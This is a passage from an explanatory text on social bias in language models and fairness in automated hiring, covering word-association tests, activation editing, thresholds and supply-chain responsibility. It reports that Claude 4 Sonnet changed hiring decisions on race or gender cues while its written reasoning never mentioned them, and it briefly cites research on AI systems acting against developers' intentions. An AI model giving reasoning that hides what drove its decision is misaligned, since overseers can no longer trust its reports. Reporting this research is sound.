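In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for bias that such training might leave behind. They studied eight fine-tuned models, including GPT-4. When a question invited a stereotype but gave too little information for an answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. They then gave the models an indirect test, based on one that psychologists use with people. Each model received a shuffled list of words and had to write one of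 two names or groups beside each word.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) had set out the scoring in a preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*:

bias = N(a, X_a) / [N(a, X_a) + N(a, X_b)] + N(b, X_b) / [N(b, X_a) + N(b, X_b)] − 1.

Here a and b are the two groups, X_a and X_b are the words stereotypically linked to each, and N is the number of pairings. A score of 0 means no bias and 1 means a complete match with the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 paired "girl" with seven school subjects, five of them in the humanities, and "boy" with seven others, five of them in the sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When the choice was between "black" and "white", GPT-4 paired "black" with all eight negative words and "white" with all eight positive ones.

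Across more than 33,000 prompts, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which of them should lead one on management. These decisions also tended to follow the stereotype, though less strongly. The tests force a choice between two people, so they can reveal a leaning that would not show if the model assessed each person separately.

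The result for "black" may have another explanation, because the word also names a colour with old negative associations. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Aligned but Blind* by comparing Llama 3 before and after fine-tuning. When they asked the model directly whether it agreed with racist associations, biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1% after fine-tuning. In the word test, where 50% would be neutral, they rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. But when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the fine-tuned model's figure was 38.5%.

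The fine-tuned model's activations suggested that it treated "black" and "white" in ambiguous prompts as colours. Sun and colleagues think its safety training therefore had no effect on those prompts. They count an answer as biased whenever someone could reasonably read it as racial, so the rise to 91.4% may overstate how much racial bias increased. Still, the results suggest that fine-tuning taught the model to react to recognisable mentions of race without removing the underlying association.

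If that is right, making a model more aware of race should reduce its bias. When Sun and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model on 431 examples that treated the two words as racial terms, biased answers in the word test fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, and biased answers to direct questions also fell. However, some versions answered about 17% of prompts with vague positive statements instead of a choice. Changing only the early layers kept this to 3.7%.

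Reasoning before answering can have a similar effect. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes with models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model family | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
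| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the change. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone of the word "cause". This fits the idea that a model's training about stereotypes can take effect when it reasons, while the associations remain in place for prompts that call for a quick answer.

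### Hiring prompts in realistic settings

Interview decisions matter more to an applicant than word tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models pairs of applications that differed only in signs of race or gender, and asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

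The instructions worked in a simple prompt, where the gap in interview rates was close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. In Mistral Small, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap in some leading models, but the gap returned when the prompt also included the order to accept only the top 10%.

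For 63 applications, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signals changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing names would not be enough to prevent such bias, because models also responded to membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college.

These gaps all favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, whereas Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 recommended Black candidates for secretarial jobs and white candidates for executive ones. Karvonen and Marks had models decide whether to interview a person, while Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 choose which of two people belonged in which job. Fine-tuning may have overcorrected the interview decision because it is more familiar, much as Google's tuning overcorrected pictures, but Karvonen and Marks did not establish the cause. They tested whether the language about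 diversity on Meta's careers page was responsible, but the gap remained after they deleted it.

Their alternative was to edit the activations. At each layer of the model, they proceeded as follows:

1. Average the activations for texts about each of two groups, such as men and women.
2. Take the difference between the averages, adjust it for how much each number normally varies, and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction u.
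3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. While the model runs, move every activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

The term ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along u. If the average position is 4 for men and 2 for women, the correction moves every activation to 3. The model can then no longer use differences along u, while the components at right angles to u stay the same. Karvonen and Marks made one such correction for race and another for gender.

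The researchers calculated the directions from short invented scenarios and applied them to real résumés. In all four open models they tested, the gaps fell below 2.5 points and usually below 1, including the gap caused by college membership. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the others. The method clearly held up better than instructions, but only someone with access to a model's internals can use it. The tests covered two racial groups and two genders, and most included no detailed job description.

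### Whether the bias has gone

An edit can change a model's answers and still leave the original information inside it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested edits designed to switch the gender that Llama 2 expresses in its output. A new classifier recovered the original gender from the model's activations 78% of the time before any edit and between 89% and 99% of the time after three common edits. A newer method lowered the rate to 63%, but it also removed some information about people's professions. Karvonen and Marks instead moved activations to a midpoint, so these figures do not show how much information their method leaves.

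Edits can also remove the mention of a group but leave the insult in place. In *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026), a model meant to counter the claim "Boys are careless" replied that people of all genders lack awareness and responsibility. Bias of this kind remained in 5 of 47 outputs.

Behavioural training therefore seems mostly to hide a bias. Fine-tuned models answer direct questions well, but biased associations return when a prompt is indirect, and differences between groups can appear in either direction when the setting changes. Hiding a bias can be enough for a product with a narrow purpose, provided the developer tests it with the kinds of prompts and documents its users will supply. It is a weaker safeguard for a base model, because the developer can't foresee every use.

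Changing the data acts earlier than training the behaviour. The small-model experiments show that it can reduce the associations a model forms, but not that it eliminates them. A crude filter can also add a new imbalance, as happened with C4 and DALL-E 2. A developer who filters should at least count what the filter removes for each group, as OpenAI did with captions.

Adding examples may be safer than deleting them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a different problem, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Once the training data included extra examples of AI behaving well, filtering out other writing about AI brought only marginal gains, too small to justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful text.

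## The moral difference between repairing a record and compensating for an injustice

In the hiring files, reviewers marked 50% of group A and 30% of group B suitable. Two different histories could explain this gap. In "the reviewer case", the reviewers missed 200 of group B's 500 qualified applicants. In "the college case", a training college had refused to admit group B, so only 300 of the group's applicants were qualified and the labels are accurate.

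Suppose the employer interviews A applicants with a recorded chance above 0.50 and B applicants with one above 0.30. It runs the same software on the same files in both cases, but the effect differs.

| | Reviewer case | College case |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified B applicants | 500 | 300 |
| B applicants marked suitable | 300 | 300 |
| True chance a B applicant needs | 50% | 30% |
| True chance an A applicant needs | 50% | 50% |

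In the reviewer case, the lower threshold corrects an error, and everyone still needs the same true chance of being qualified. In the college case, it compensates for an injustice, so an applicant from group B with a 40% chance gets an interview and one from group A with the same chance does not. That may be justified, but the justification has to come from what the college did, because the files contain no mistake.

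The reviewers' error also determines the size of the correction, since a 40% miss rate leads only to 0.30. Nothing in the college case favours 0.30 over 0.20 or 0.40, so someone has to decide how much redress group B should get, whether this employer owes it, and whether group A applicants should bear part of the burden.

Real files may contain both recording errors and the effects of injustice. Suppose the college's policy left 400 B applicants qualified and the reviewers missed 100 of them at random. A threshold of 0.375 would correct the reviewers' error. An employer that lowered the threshold to 0.30 would accept B applicants with a 40% true chance of being qualified, and that further step would be redress.

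### What the employer has to assume

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the measurements it has and the decisions it makes. For example, a university may want persistent students but have only applicants' answers to a questionnaire about persistence. Because nobody can observe the real quality directly, any claim to fairness rests on an assumption about how that quality relates to the measurements.

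"On the (Im)possibility of Fairness" describes two assumptions about how measurements relate to people's real qualities. "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements are accurate enough to compare people. "We're all equal" means that the real qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so a gap in the measurements is an error.

Each assumption supports a different method. If the measurements are accurate, a rule that gives similar scores to people with similar measurements is fair to individuals. If the groups are equal, a rule that gives them similar results avoids discrimination, no matter how distorted the measurements are. Both rules fail when the groups differ and the measurements exaggerate the difference. Treating people according to their measurements then puts group B at an unfair disadvantage, and equalising the results does the same to group A. Friedler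 and colleagues also proved that no yes-or-no decision can be perfectly fair to individuals, because two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

"We're all equal" can also mean that a decision-maker believes the groups differ but should be treated as equal, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues combine the two meanings in one axiom because the mathematics is the same, but the meanings differ morally as much as the reviewer case and the college case do.

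Repairing a record and compensating for an injustice also require different evidence. By rereading a sample of rejected B applications, the employer could learn whether the groups really differ, but not whether it should ignore a real difference. On the second question, Friedler and colleagues draw on John Roemer, who argued that people should answer for their efforts and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. The disagreement is then partly about when to correct for unequal circumstances. An employer may think that schools should have given everyone an equal start and that hiring should reward what people have done since, or it may think that society should still be equalising opportunities at the hiring stage.

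The facts are often unknown as well. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of police who arrest one group more often than another for the same crime. If both groups reoffend equally often, their recorded rates will still differ. Longer sentences for the group with more arrests would then hardly be justified, but a court has only the arrest records to go by.

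### Correcting only what is false

One view is that an employer should correct false records and leave true ones alone. The 200 applicants in the reviewer case have a strong complaint that doesn't depend on any theory of history, because the files contain a false statement about each of them. If interviews are limited, correcting the labels will take places from some A applicants, but they had those places only because of the mistake. By leaving true records alone, the employer also avoids guessing how B applicants would have done at a college they never attended.

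A label is true or false only in relation to what it is supposed to measure. Friedler and colleagues point out that an admissions office might want to know what applicants have achieved so far, or what potential they were born with. An employer faces a similar choice. If it needs people who can start work tomorrow, "unqualified" is true of the B applicants whom the college turned away. If it plans to train its recruits for a year, it needs to know who will be good at the job afterwards, and the same label may be false for many of those applicants.

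The choice of what a model predicts can therefore turn what looked like redress into the correction of an error, as it did when Obermeyer and colleagues predicted patients' illnesses instead of their costs. An employer could abuse this by redefining "qualified" until the groups qualified at equal rates. One safeguard is for the employer to choose a target it can check later, such as performance after the year's training.

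### Offsetting differences that are true but unjust

A second view is that accurate records are not enough if they describe the results of injustice. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) sort fairness measures by how they treat existing inequality. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduces every label perfectly will always satisfy it, and "bias transforming" otherwise. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration are bias preserving, but demographic parity is bias transforming, because a classifier that perfectly reproduced the decisions in the hiring files would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

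Wachter and colleagues object that bias-preserving measures treat the past as a neutral starting point. Even a label that seems more objective than managers' opinions, such as whether a recruit passed probation, can reflect unfair treatment, because a hostile workplace can make people fail and the label exists only for people whom a manager chose to hire. Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about individuals, partly because they read European Union law as aiming at more than formally equal treatment.

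The main example is the grading of English A-levels, the exams that decide university places, in 2020. The pandemic had stopped the exams, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that fitted students' grades to their school's past results. A strong student at a school with weak results could not get the grade she deserved. Black, Asian and minority ethnic students and poorer students were more likely to have their grades lowered. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades to match teachers' predictions.

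The episode contains both kinds of unfairness. The cap gave strong students false grades, just as the reviewers gave qualified B applicants false labels. The authorities could correct the grades within weeks, but Wachter and colleagues stress that this did nothing about unequal access to good teaching and tutoring, which had held down results at some schools for years. A student who had learned less because of poor teaching might have received an accurate grade and still have suffered an injustice.

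The two categories are less useful for predicting what a measure will do to an imperfect model. Equal opportunity is bias preserving by definition, yet in the hiring case with strong and weak applicants, an equal opportunity constraint made the model accept the strong B applicants whom ordinary training had rejected. The definition identifies which inequalities a measure would tolerate in a model that reproduced the records perfectly, which real models rarely do.

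The categories also don't supply a moral argument. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a reader who sees nothing wrong with existing inequality has no reason to object to preserving it. The American legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argued in 2021 that the fact that an action would compound an earlier injustice is a reason not to do it. The employer in the college case did not exclude anyone from training. But when it rejects people for lacking the training that the college wrongly denied them, it disadvantages them further because of the effect of that earlier wrong. Under Hellman's principle, other reasons can outweigh the reason not to do this, so a hospital could still insist that its surgeons have trained.

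Benjamin Eidelson, also a legal philosopher, questioned in the same year whether the main problem is a personal complaint about the past. Eidelson considers it a greater concern that accurate selection can keep ranking the same groups last, which undermines equal status and opportunity in the future.

A lower threshold for all B applicants is easier to defend on Eidelson's grounds than on Hellman's. Hellman's aim is to avoid compounding a wrong done to particular people, but some B applicants may have grown up abroad and never dealt with the college. The lower threshold would help them without serving that aim, and it would do nothing for an A applicant whom some other injustice kept out of training. Eidelson's aim is to break up a pattern between groups, so it matters much less which B applicants the college harmed.

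### One threshold for everyone

A third view is that the standard should not depend on a person's group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, start from the costs and benefits of each decision. For the employer, let r be an applicant's true chance of being qualified. Let b₁ be the benefit of interviewing a qualified person and b₀ the benefit of rejecting an unqualified one. Let c₁ be the cost of interviewing an unqualified person and c₀ the cost of rejecting a qualified one. The expected values are then

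interview: b₁r − c₁(1 − r)

reject: b₀(1 − r) − c₀r.

An interview is the better choice when

r ≥ (b₀ + c₁) / (b₀ + b₁ + c₀ + c₁).

If all four amounts are equal, the threshold is 50%. If interviewing the wrong person costs very little, the threshold is lower. If the amounts are the same for everyone, the best threshold is too. A stricter threshold for group B would exclude people worth interviewing, and a more lenient one would include people who are not.

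Corbett-Davies and Goel want the most accurate estimate of r, which sometimes requires knowing a person's group. In a later, expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) report that women in Broward County, Florida, with a score of seven on the COMPAS risk tool reoffended about 55% of the time, and men with the same score about 65%. A judge who treats the scores alike holds women to a stricter standard. Similarly, a model that ignores race underestimates the risk of diabetes in Asian patients, who have a higher rate of the disease than other patients of the same age and body mass index. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that race-specific estimates may encourage false ideas about innate differences.

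In the reviewer case, a single threshold on true chances therefore leads to the 0.30 cut-off for group B. The argument counts against a separate cut-off only in the college case. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a conflict between group-specific thresholds, which can equalise selection rates but treat similar individuals differently, and a single threshold, which does the reverse. In the reviewer case, this conflict disappears once "similar" means having the same true chance rather than the same recorded score.

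People who object to any use of group membership must either leave the reviewers' errors in place or correct the labels. Once the labels are corrected, the model can apply one threshold without knowing anyone's group, so these people have an especially strong reason to repair the data.

The single-threshold argument also casts doubt on measures such as equal opportunity. Suppose that applicants in the college case again have either an 80% or a 20% chance of being qualified. Group A has 500 strong applicants and 500 weak ones, so about 500 of its members are qualified. Group B has about 167 strong applicants and 833 weak ones, so about 300 are qualified. A threshold of 50% accepts only the strong applicants in both groups. It selects 80% of the qualified people in group A but only 44% of those in group B, even though applicants with the same chance get the same decision.

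A group's error rate depends both on where the threshold is and on how many of its members are far from it, which Corbett-Davies and Goel call the problem of infra-marginality. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) cites the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who proposed comparing people at the borderline instead. If 50% of borderline applicants from group A are qualified, compared with 80% from group B, the employer is holding group B to a higher standard.

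However, Ayres's test needs true outcomes. If the employer in the reviewer case applied an uncorrected threshold of 0.50, 50% of borderline applicants in each group would be labelled qualified, while the true figure for group B was 83%. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that label bias has no easy solution, and suggest predicting outcomes less prone to it, such as arrests for violent offences instead of minor ones.

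The estimates must also use the available information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank can use the resulting scores to refuse creditworthy minority applicants, even if the scores are calibrated for every group. Applying one threshold to everyone does not protect applicants from a bank that chooses a poor estimate.

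Corbett-Davies and Goel do not rule out group-specific standards altogether. Costs and benefits may differ between people, places may be limited, and a decision may affect people other than the applicant. For instance, different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth over time, and a diverse class may benefit all its students.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that a mathematical fairness rule is a poor way for an institution to pursue such aims. They simulated a college with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them, and imposed five fairness rules based on assumptions about cause and effect. Under each rule, another policy would have admitted both more students from the disadvantaged group and a better prepared class. This gives supporters of redress a strong practical reason to avoid such rules. A college that wants more students from group B should decide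 how much academic preparation it will trade for them and then choose its policy directly.

### Changing a label and changing a threshold

The employer in the college case could compensate for the injustice by relabelling 200 unqualified B applicants as suitable, but the files would then contain 200 false statements about identifiable people. A later user could not tell the false labels from the true ones, and might send someone to a job they had no training for. Lowering the threshold instead leaves the record unchanged and affects only how the employer uses it.

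The threshold is more honest for this reason, not because it is applied in the model. If the employer instead rescaled B applicants' scores so that a recorded 48% became 80%, the new score would be accurate in the reviewer case, but in the college case a manager who read "80% likely to be qualified" would believe something false, as would a reader of the altered labels. Reweighing raises the same problem less visibly. The weights do not describe any individual, but they can produce inflated scores that a manager will take for actual probabilities.

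A supporter of relabelling might reply that "suitable" records a decision, not a fact. If the column means "we would interview this person", the employer may change the column when it changes its policy. This defence fails once someone reads the column differently, as a developer who buys the files to predict competence will. Friedler and colleagues describe several data-editing methods as attempts to reconstruct people's real qualities on the assumption that all groups are equal. Such a method may bring the records closer to the truth if the groups really are equal and it changes the right people's records. But if equality is a moral aim rather than a fact, the edited records are fictional, and the developer should label them as fictional.

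The simplest honest arrangement is to keep the estimate separate from the decision. In the college case, a group B applicant's file could read "40% likely to be qualified; interviewed under the lower threshold for group B". Nobody who reads it will overestimate the applicant's training, and anyone who disagrees with the policy can see that it was applied.

### Equality that leaves people worse off

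In the college case with two kinds of applicant, the single threshold failed equal opportunity because it selected 80% of qualified A applicants and 44% of qualified B applicants. The employer could close the gap by selecting more B applicants or fewer A applicants, choosing at random among people with the same profile.

| | Extra B applicants interviewed | A applicants who lose an interview | Extra errors |
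|---|---|---|---|
| Raise group B's rate to 80% | 533 | 0 | 320 |
| Lower group A's rate to 44% | 0 | 222 | 133 |

A program that minimises errors under an equal opportunity constraint will select the second option. This means rejecting 222 strong applicants from group A, 178 of them qualified, without interviewing any more applicants from group B.

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it is a natural result of maximising accuracy while requiring equality. They imagine a cancer screening system that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its developer can first flag more of the uncertain cases among Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also leads to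 some unnecessary checks. At some point, further flags would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap may remain. Many fairness methods close that gap by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk, so the system misses more of their cancers without helping any Black patient.

To see how common the pattern is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran slightly modified example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The methods raised the disadvantaged group's rate and lowered the other group's. One of the methods was reweighing, so compensation through the data can have this effect too. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that readers cannot tell from the usual reports whether such a loss was necessary. The adversarial training of Zhang and colleagues is a clearer example, because almost all of the narrowing of the gap came from making the model worse for men.

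People who value equality for its own sake can accept levelling down. If they do, they must also accept that abolishing public housing would be an improvement in one respect, since nobody would have more of it than anybody else. Most egalitarians also care about people's welfare, so they need some further benefit to justify levelling down.

Two American cases show how much the purpose matters. When a court ordered the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them. White residents lost their pools, and Black residents gained nothing from a closure that expressed contempt for them. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing all marriage licences until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents took this as support, because it was temporary and put pressure on the state to change its law. A developer could act in the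 same spirit by holding back a model until it worked well for every group. An optimisation program that rejects 222 applicants because that is the most efficient way to satisfy an equation serves no such purpose.

*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) argues that fairness measures are especially likely to stop being good measures once they become constraints. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a different kind of constraint, which sets a minimum rate for every group. Worsening one group's results cannot help to meet a minimum. On US income data, they raised women's rate of positive predictions to match men's without lowering the men's rate. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. A smaller increase for women reduced it less, and they leave the choice of the minimum to the people responsible for each use.

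A minimum rate works best when the supply can grow. A clinic may be able to offer more scans, but an employer with 667 interview slots can interview another B applicant only by interviewing one fewer from group A. This is a transfer rather than levelling down, because somebody gains. The employer still has to justify the transfer as redress in the college case, while in the reviewer case it can point to the 200 people its reviewers misjudged.

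### What affected people can see and contest

Correcting a label gives an individual something definite to dispute. An applicant from group B whom the new reviewers also rejected can ask to see the file. If it shows that the reviewers overlooked a certificate, the applicant has a strong case for changing the label.

A threshold can be challenged in a different way. The employer can publish the figures 0.50 and 0.30 and the miss rate they are based on, and anyone can question whether that rate is right. A rejected applicant from group A with a recorded chance of 45% will see that group membership made the difference. Publishing the figures may cause resentment, but applicants can hardly contest an adjustment that the employer keeps secret. A fairness penalty in a training objective is the hardest to contest, because its effect is spread over the whole model.

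Equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment, because a model could favour group B on one feature and penalise it on another so that the two effects cancel out. Ferrara proposes a test in which an auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second classifier to predict people's group from those contributions. If it predicts better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently. But the test could also flag a proper correction in the reviewer case, where the model ought to interpret a B applicant's record differently, so someone still has to examine the reason for the difference.

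Reports often give only the gap between groups, but as Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, a reader needs each group's own rate to find out who gained and who lost. For example, the gap falls to zero under both of the employer's options in the table. An employer could publish both groups' rates before and after the adjustment.

The A-level students were unusually well placed to protest. Each could compare their grade with a teacher's prediction, and the link between the grade and their school's past results was easy to explain. Most job applicants, by contrast, learn only that they did not get an interview.

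In the college case, even full access to the file would do little to help a rejected B applicant, because the record is accurate. The complaint is about the college's past policy and the employer's decision to rely on its results, so the applicant would need a way to challenge the hiring policy itself.

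## Who should do the correcting: data supplier, developer or deployer

A rejected applicant who wants to challenge a decision has to know which organisation to complain to. If an employer trained the model on its own reviewers' marks, the complaint goes to the employer. It is less clear where to complain when a recruitment agency labels the applications, a software company trains the classifier and a supermarket chain uses it. All three contribute to the rejection of qualified applicants from group B, and none could have caused it alone.

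Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computer systems are especially prone to it because groups of people build them, often using other people's components. Cobbe, Veale and Singh cite her argument in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) and think the problem has since become harder. Many companies now rent out models as online services, so they keep control of a component while their customers use it.

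### Four grounds for responsibility

An organisation might have a duty to correct a bias because it caused the bias, can fix it, knows about it or profits from the system.

The agency has a duty to correct the labels because its reviewers caused the 200 mistakes. It can't set a threshold in someone else's software, but it could supply the reviewers' miss rate or help to pay for the adjustment. The software company shares the blame if it trained on the labels without checking a sample. In the college case, where a training college had excluded group B and the labels are accurate, none of the three organisations caused the disadvantage. If the supermarket chain owes group B a lower threshold in that case, the reason must be something other than causation.

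The work is divided differently if each organisation corrects what it can. The agency can review the files again, the software company can change the training objective, and the supermarket chain may control the cut-off. An organisation that can fix a fault is not necessarily to blame for it. But applicants lose interviews while the organisations argue about blame, so one that can fix the fault has good reason to act first and recover the cost later.

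Each organisation also knows something different. The agency knows who the reviewers were and what instructions they followed. The software company sees only the group totals, which could result from either the reviewers' mistakes or the college's exclusion. The supermarket chain eventually learns who was qualified. If 54% of A applicants with a score of 54% turn out to be qualified, but 90% of B applicants with the same score do, the chain has evidence of the 40% miss rate. It gets no such evidence if no B applicant scores high enough for an interview. A duty based only on what an organisation knows would reward it for not looking, so the duty should cover whatever the organisation could find out at a reasonable cost.

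All three organisations earn or save money from the system, but this is a better guide to who should pay for the correcting than to who should do it. For example, the supermarket chain could pay more for software trained on twice-reviewed data, even though it cannot review the files itself.

| Ground | Correcting the labels | Compensating in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the bias | Agency | Agency, by supplying the miss rate or paying |
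| Being able to fix it | Agency | Software company, or the chain if it controls the cut-off |
| Knowing of it | Agency, which knows how the reviewers worked | Chain, which learns who was qualified |
| Profiting from the system | All three, as a share of the cost | All three, as a share of the cost |

Legal scholars have proposed similar lists. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, would allocate duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm, and leaves out profit. Such lists help explain why an organisation has a duty, but they don't settle which organisation should act first when the grounds conflict.

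### Starting with the supplier

The best argument for starting with the agency is that one review of the rejected B files would help every company that buys the dataset.

A supplier that cannot correct its data can at least describe the faults. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a "datasheet", like those electronics manufacturers provide with their components. It would cover why and how people collected the data, how they cleaned and labelled it, and which uses it suits.

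*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for the people who create datasets and 11 for those who use them. Creators should explain who chose the labels and how the labels were produced, and point out any with a high risk of bias, such as those that depend on personal judgement. They should also describe any changes to the data and any attempt to reduce bias. Alderman and colleagues consider it good practice to supply the original data alongside any changed version.

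Responsibility is divided this way because some faults are visible only to the data's creator. Pulse oximeters, for instance, overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. A developer cannot tell from a column of oxygen readings which device took them.

Users of a dataset have to report how well their system works for each group. They should also document any method they used to change its performance for particular groups, including whether thresholds differ between groups. Alderman and colleagues do not endorse such methods, because researchers still disagree about their validity. The recommendations therefore mainly cover who should disclose a bias and leave open who should correct it.

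Disclosure alone would not help the 200 misjudged applicants, because a datasheet that reported the 40% miss rate would still leave the false labels in the hiring files. The agency may also not know whether its customers want people who can start at once or people they can train, and the right label depends on which they want.

### Starting with the developer

The developer is the only organisation that works with both the data and the model. It chooses what the model predicts, so it is responsible for faults such as using health costs to stand for health needs. It is also more likely than a deployer such as a supermarket chain to employ people who can measure bias. In a case against Workday, which sells hiring software, American courts have had to consider how far a developer shares an employer's liability.

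A developer's choices can also be hard for others to reverse. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied this with pictures of land birds and water birds. They treated the background of each picture, land or water, as the protected characteristic. Their classifiers learned to identify the birds by minimising

L = prediction error + α × unfairness,

where α sets how strongly the developer penalises unfairness. Hopkins and colleagues then played the part of a second developer, who adapts the finished classifier with new pictures and a fairness penalty of its own. They varied both penalties and three measures of fairness, and trained more than 10,000 models.

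The stronger the first developer's penalty, the more accuracy the second had to give up for a given level of fairness. The first developer's choice of fairness measure affected this trade-off more than the second's did. Hopkins and colleagues also showed mathematically that a second developer can undo the original correction, but doing so makes the second developer's other aims harder to reach. Bird pictures are very different from job applications, so the size of the effect may not be the same in hiring. Still, a company that buys an adapted model cannot assume it is free to choose its own idea of fairness.

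This is a reason to hold the first developer responsible, but also for that developer to be cautious. A software company that serves 50 employers does not know how each will use its scores. If it builds a strong correction into the model, it may impose the wrong correction on many of them.

### Starting with the deployer

The supermarket chain decides who gets an interview, and applicants deal with it directly. It also has the strongest claim to decide in the college case. A lower threshold there is a policy of redress, which the chain should choose openly and defend to applicants from both groups. A software company that built the same policy into its scores would be making a moral decision for employers who might not know about it.

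*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* keeps the main responsibility with the organisation that uses a system, but explains why this organisation may not know about a risk. Suppliers and developers may keep information confidential for commercial reasons, or may not realise that they have created a risk. The risk may also arise only when several companies' components work together, so that nobody could have noticed it before the system was in use.

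New York City made employers alone responsible for auditing automated hiring tools. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, report that only 5% of employers posted the required audits, and that vendors could decline to take part by citing trade secrets. The other employers did not necessarily break the rule, since some may not have used a tool it covers, but the low figure gives little reason to think that employers can handle the audits without help.

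Cobbe and colleagues warn that a duty can also fall on an organisation that cannot fulfil it. If a regulator held the supermarket chain responsible for how the software company trained its model, the chain might pretend to comply, and the software company, which could have complied, would not be held responsible.

### What happens in practice

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that their work could do harm, but they usually thought preventing it was the job of someone earlier or later in the chain.

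One engineer interviewed built machine translation demonstrations from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the software he used, because it came from an open-source project. He also did not check the translations for bias, because he expected the next engineer to know about the problem. "I believe that the final responsibility lies at the client's side," he said. Another interviewee, who worked on general methods for improving models, compared himself to someone who builds machines for making pipes, which a customer then turns into gun barrels.

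Documentation did not solve this. Some teams had temporary contractors fill in model cards, which describe models as datasheets describe data. A student building cancer-detection software did not know how an X-ray machine worked, so Widder and Nafus doubt that a better description of the images would have helped him much. But nearly half of the interviewees brought up privacy laws or similar rules, which suggests that outside requirements can give people in different companies a shared sense of what they must do.

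The study interviewed only 27 people, some recruited through existing contacts, so it cannot establish how common these attitudes are, but it does show how conscientious people can leave a known problem to each other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each organisation can plausibly blame another.

The attitudes also have a practical basis. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see the rest of its supply chain. It knows the companies it deals with and perhaps the companies they deal with, but often nobody further away. The supermarket chain might know that its software company bought data from an agency without knowing that the agency had hired another firm to do the labelling. Even companies that deal with each other directly know little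 about each other's work, so often no organisation understands both how a system was built and how people use it.

Sharma and Molamohammadi apply this to hiring, where employers may combine tools from several vendors. A program that extracts information from résumés may show no bias when its maker tests it, but contribute to discrimination once an employer connects it to a particular ranking program and cut-off. Each company may believe it complies with the law although the whole system is biased. They base their conclusions on a review of research and regulation, not on their own tests of hiring systems.

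### Correcting twice, or not at all

This lack of knowledge can lead to two opposite mistakes. The first is a missed correction, where each organisation assumes that another has dealt with the bias. The agency expects buyers to test its labels, the software company believes it has bought clean data, and the supermarket chain trusts the software. The 83% requirement for group B then stays in place.

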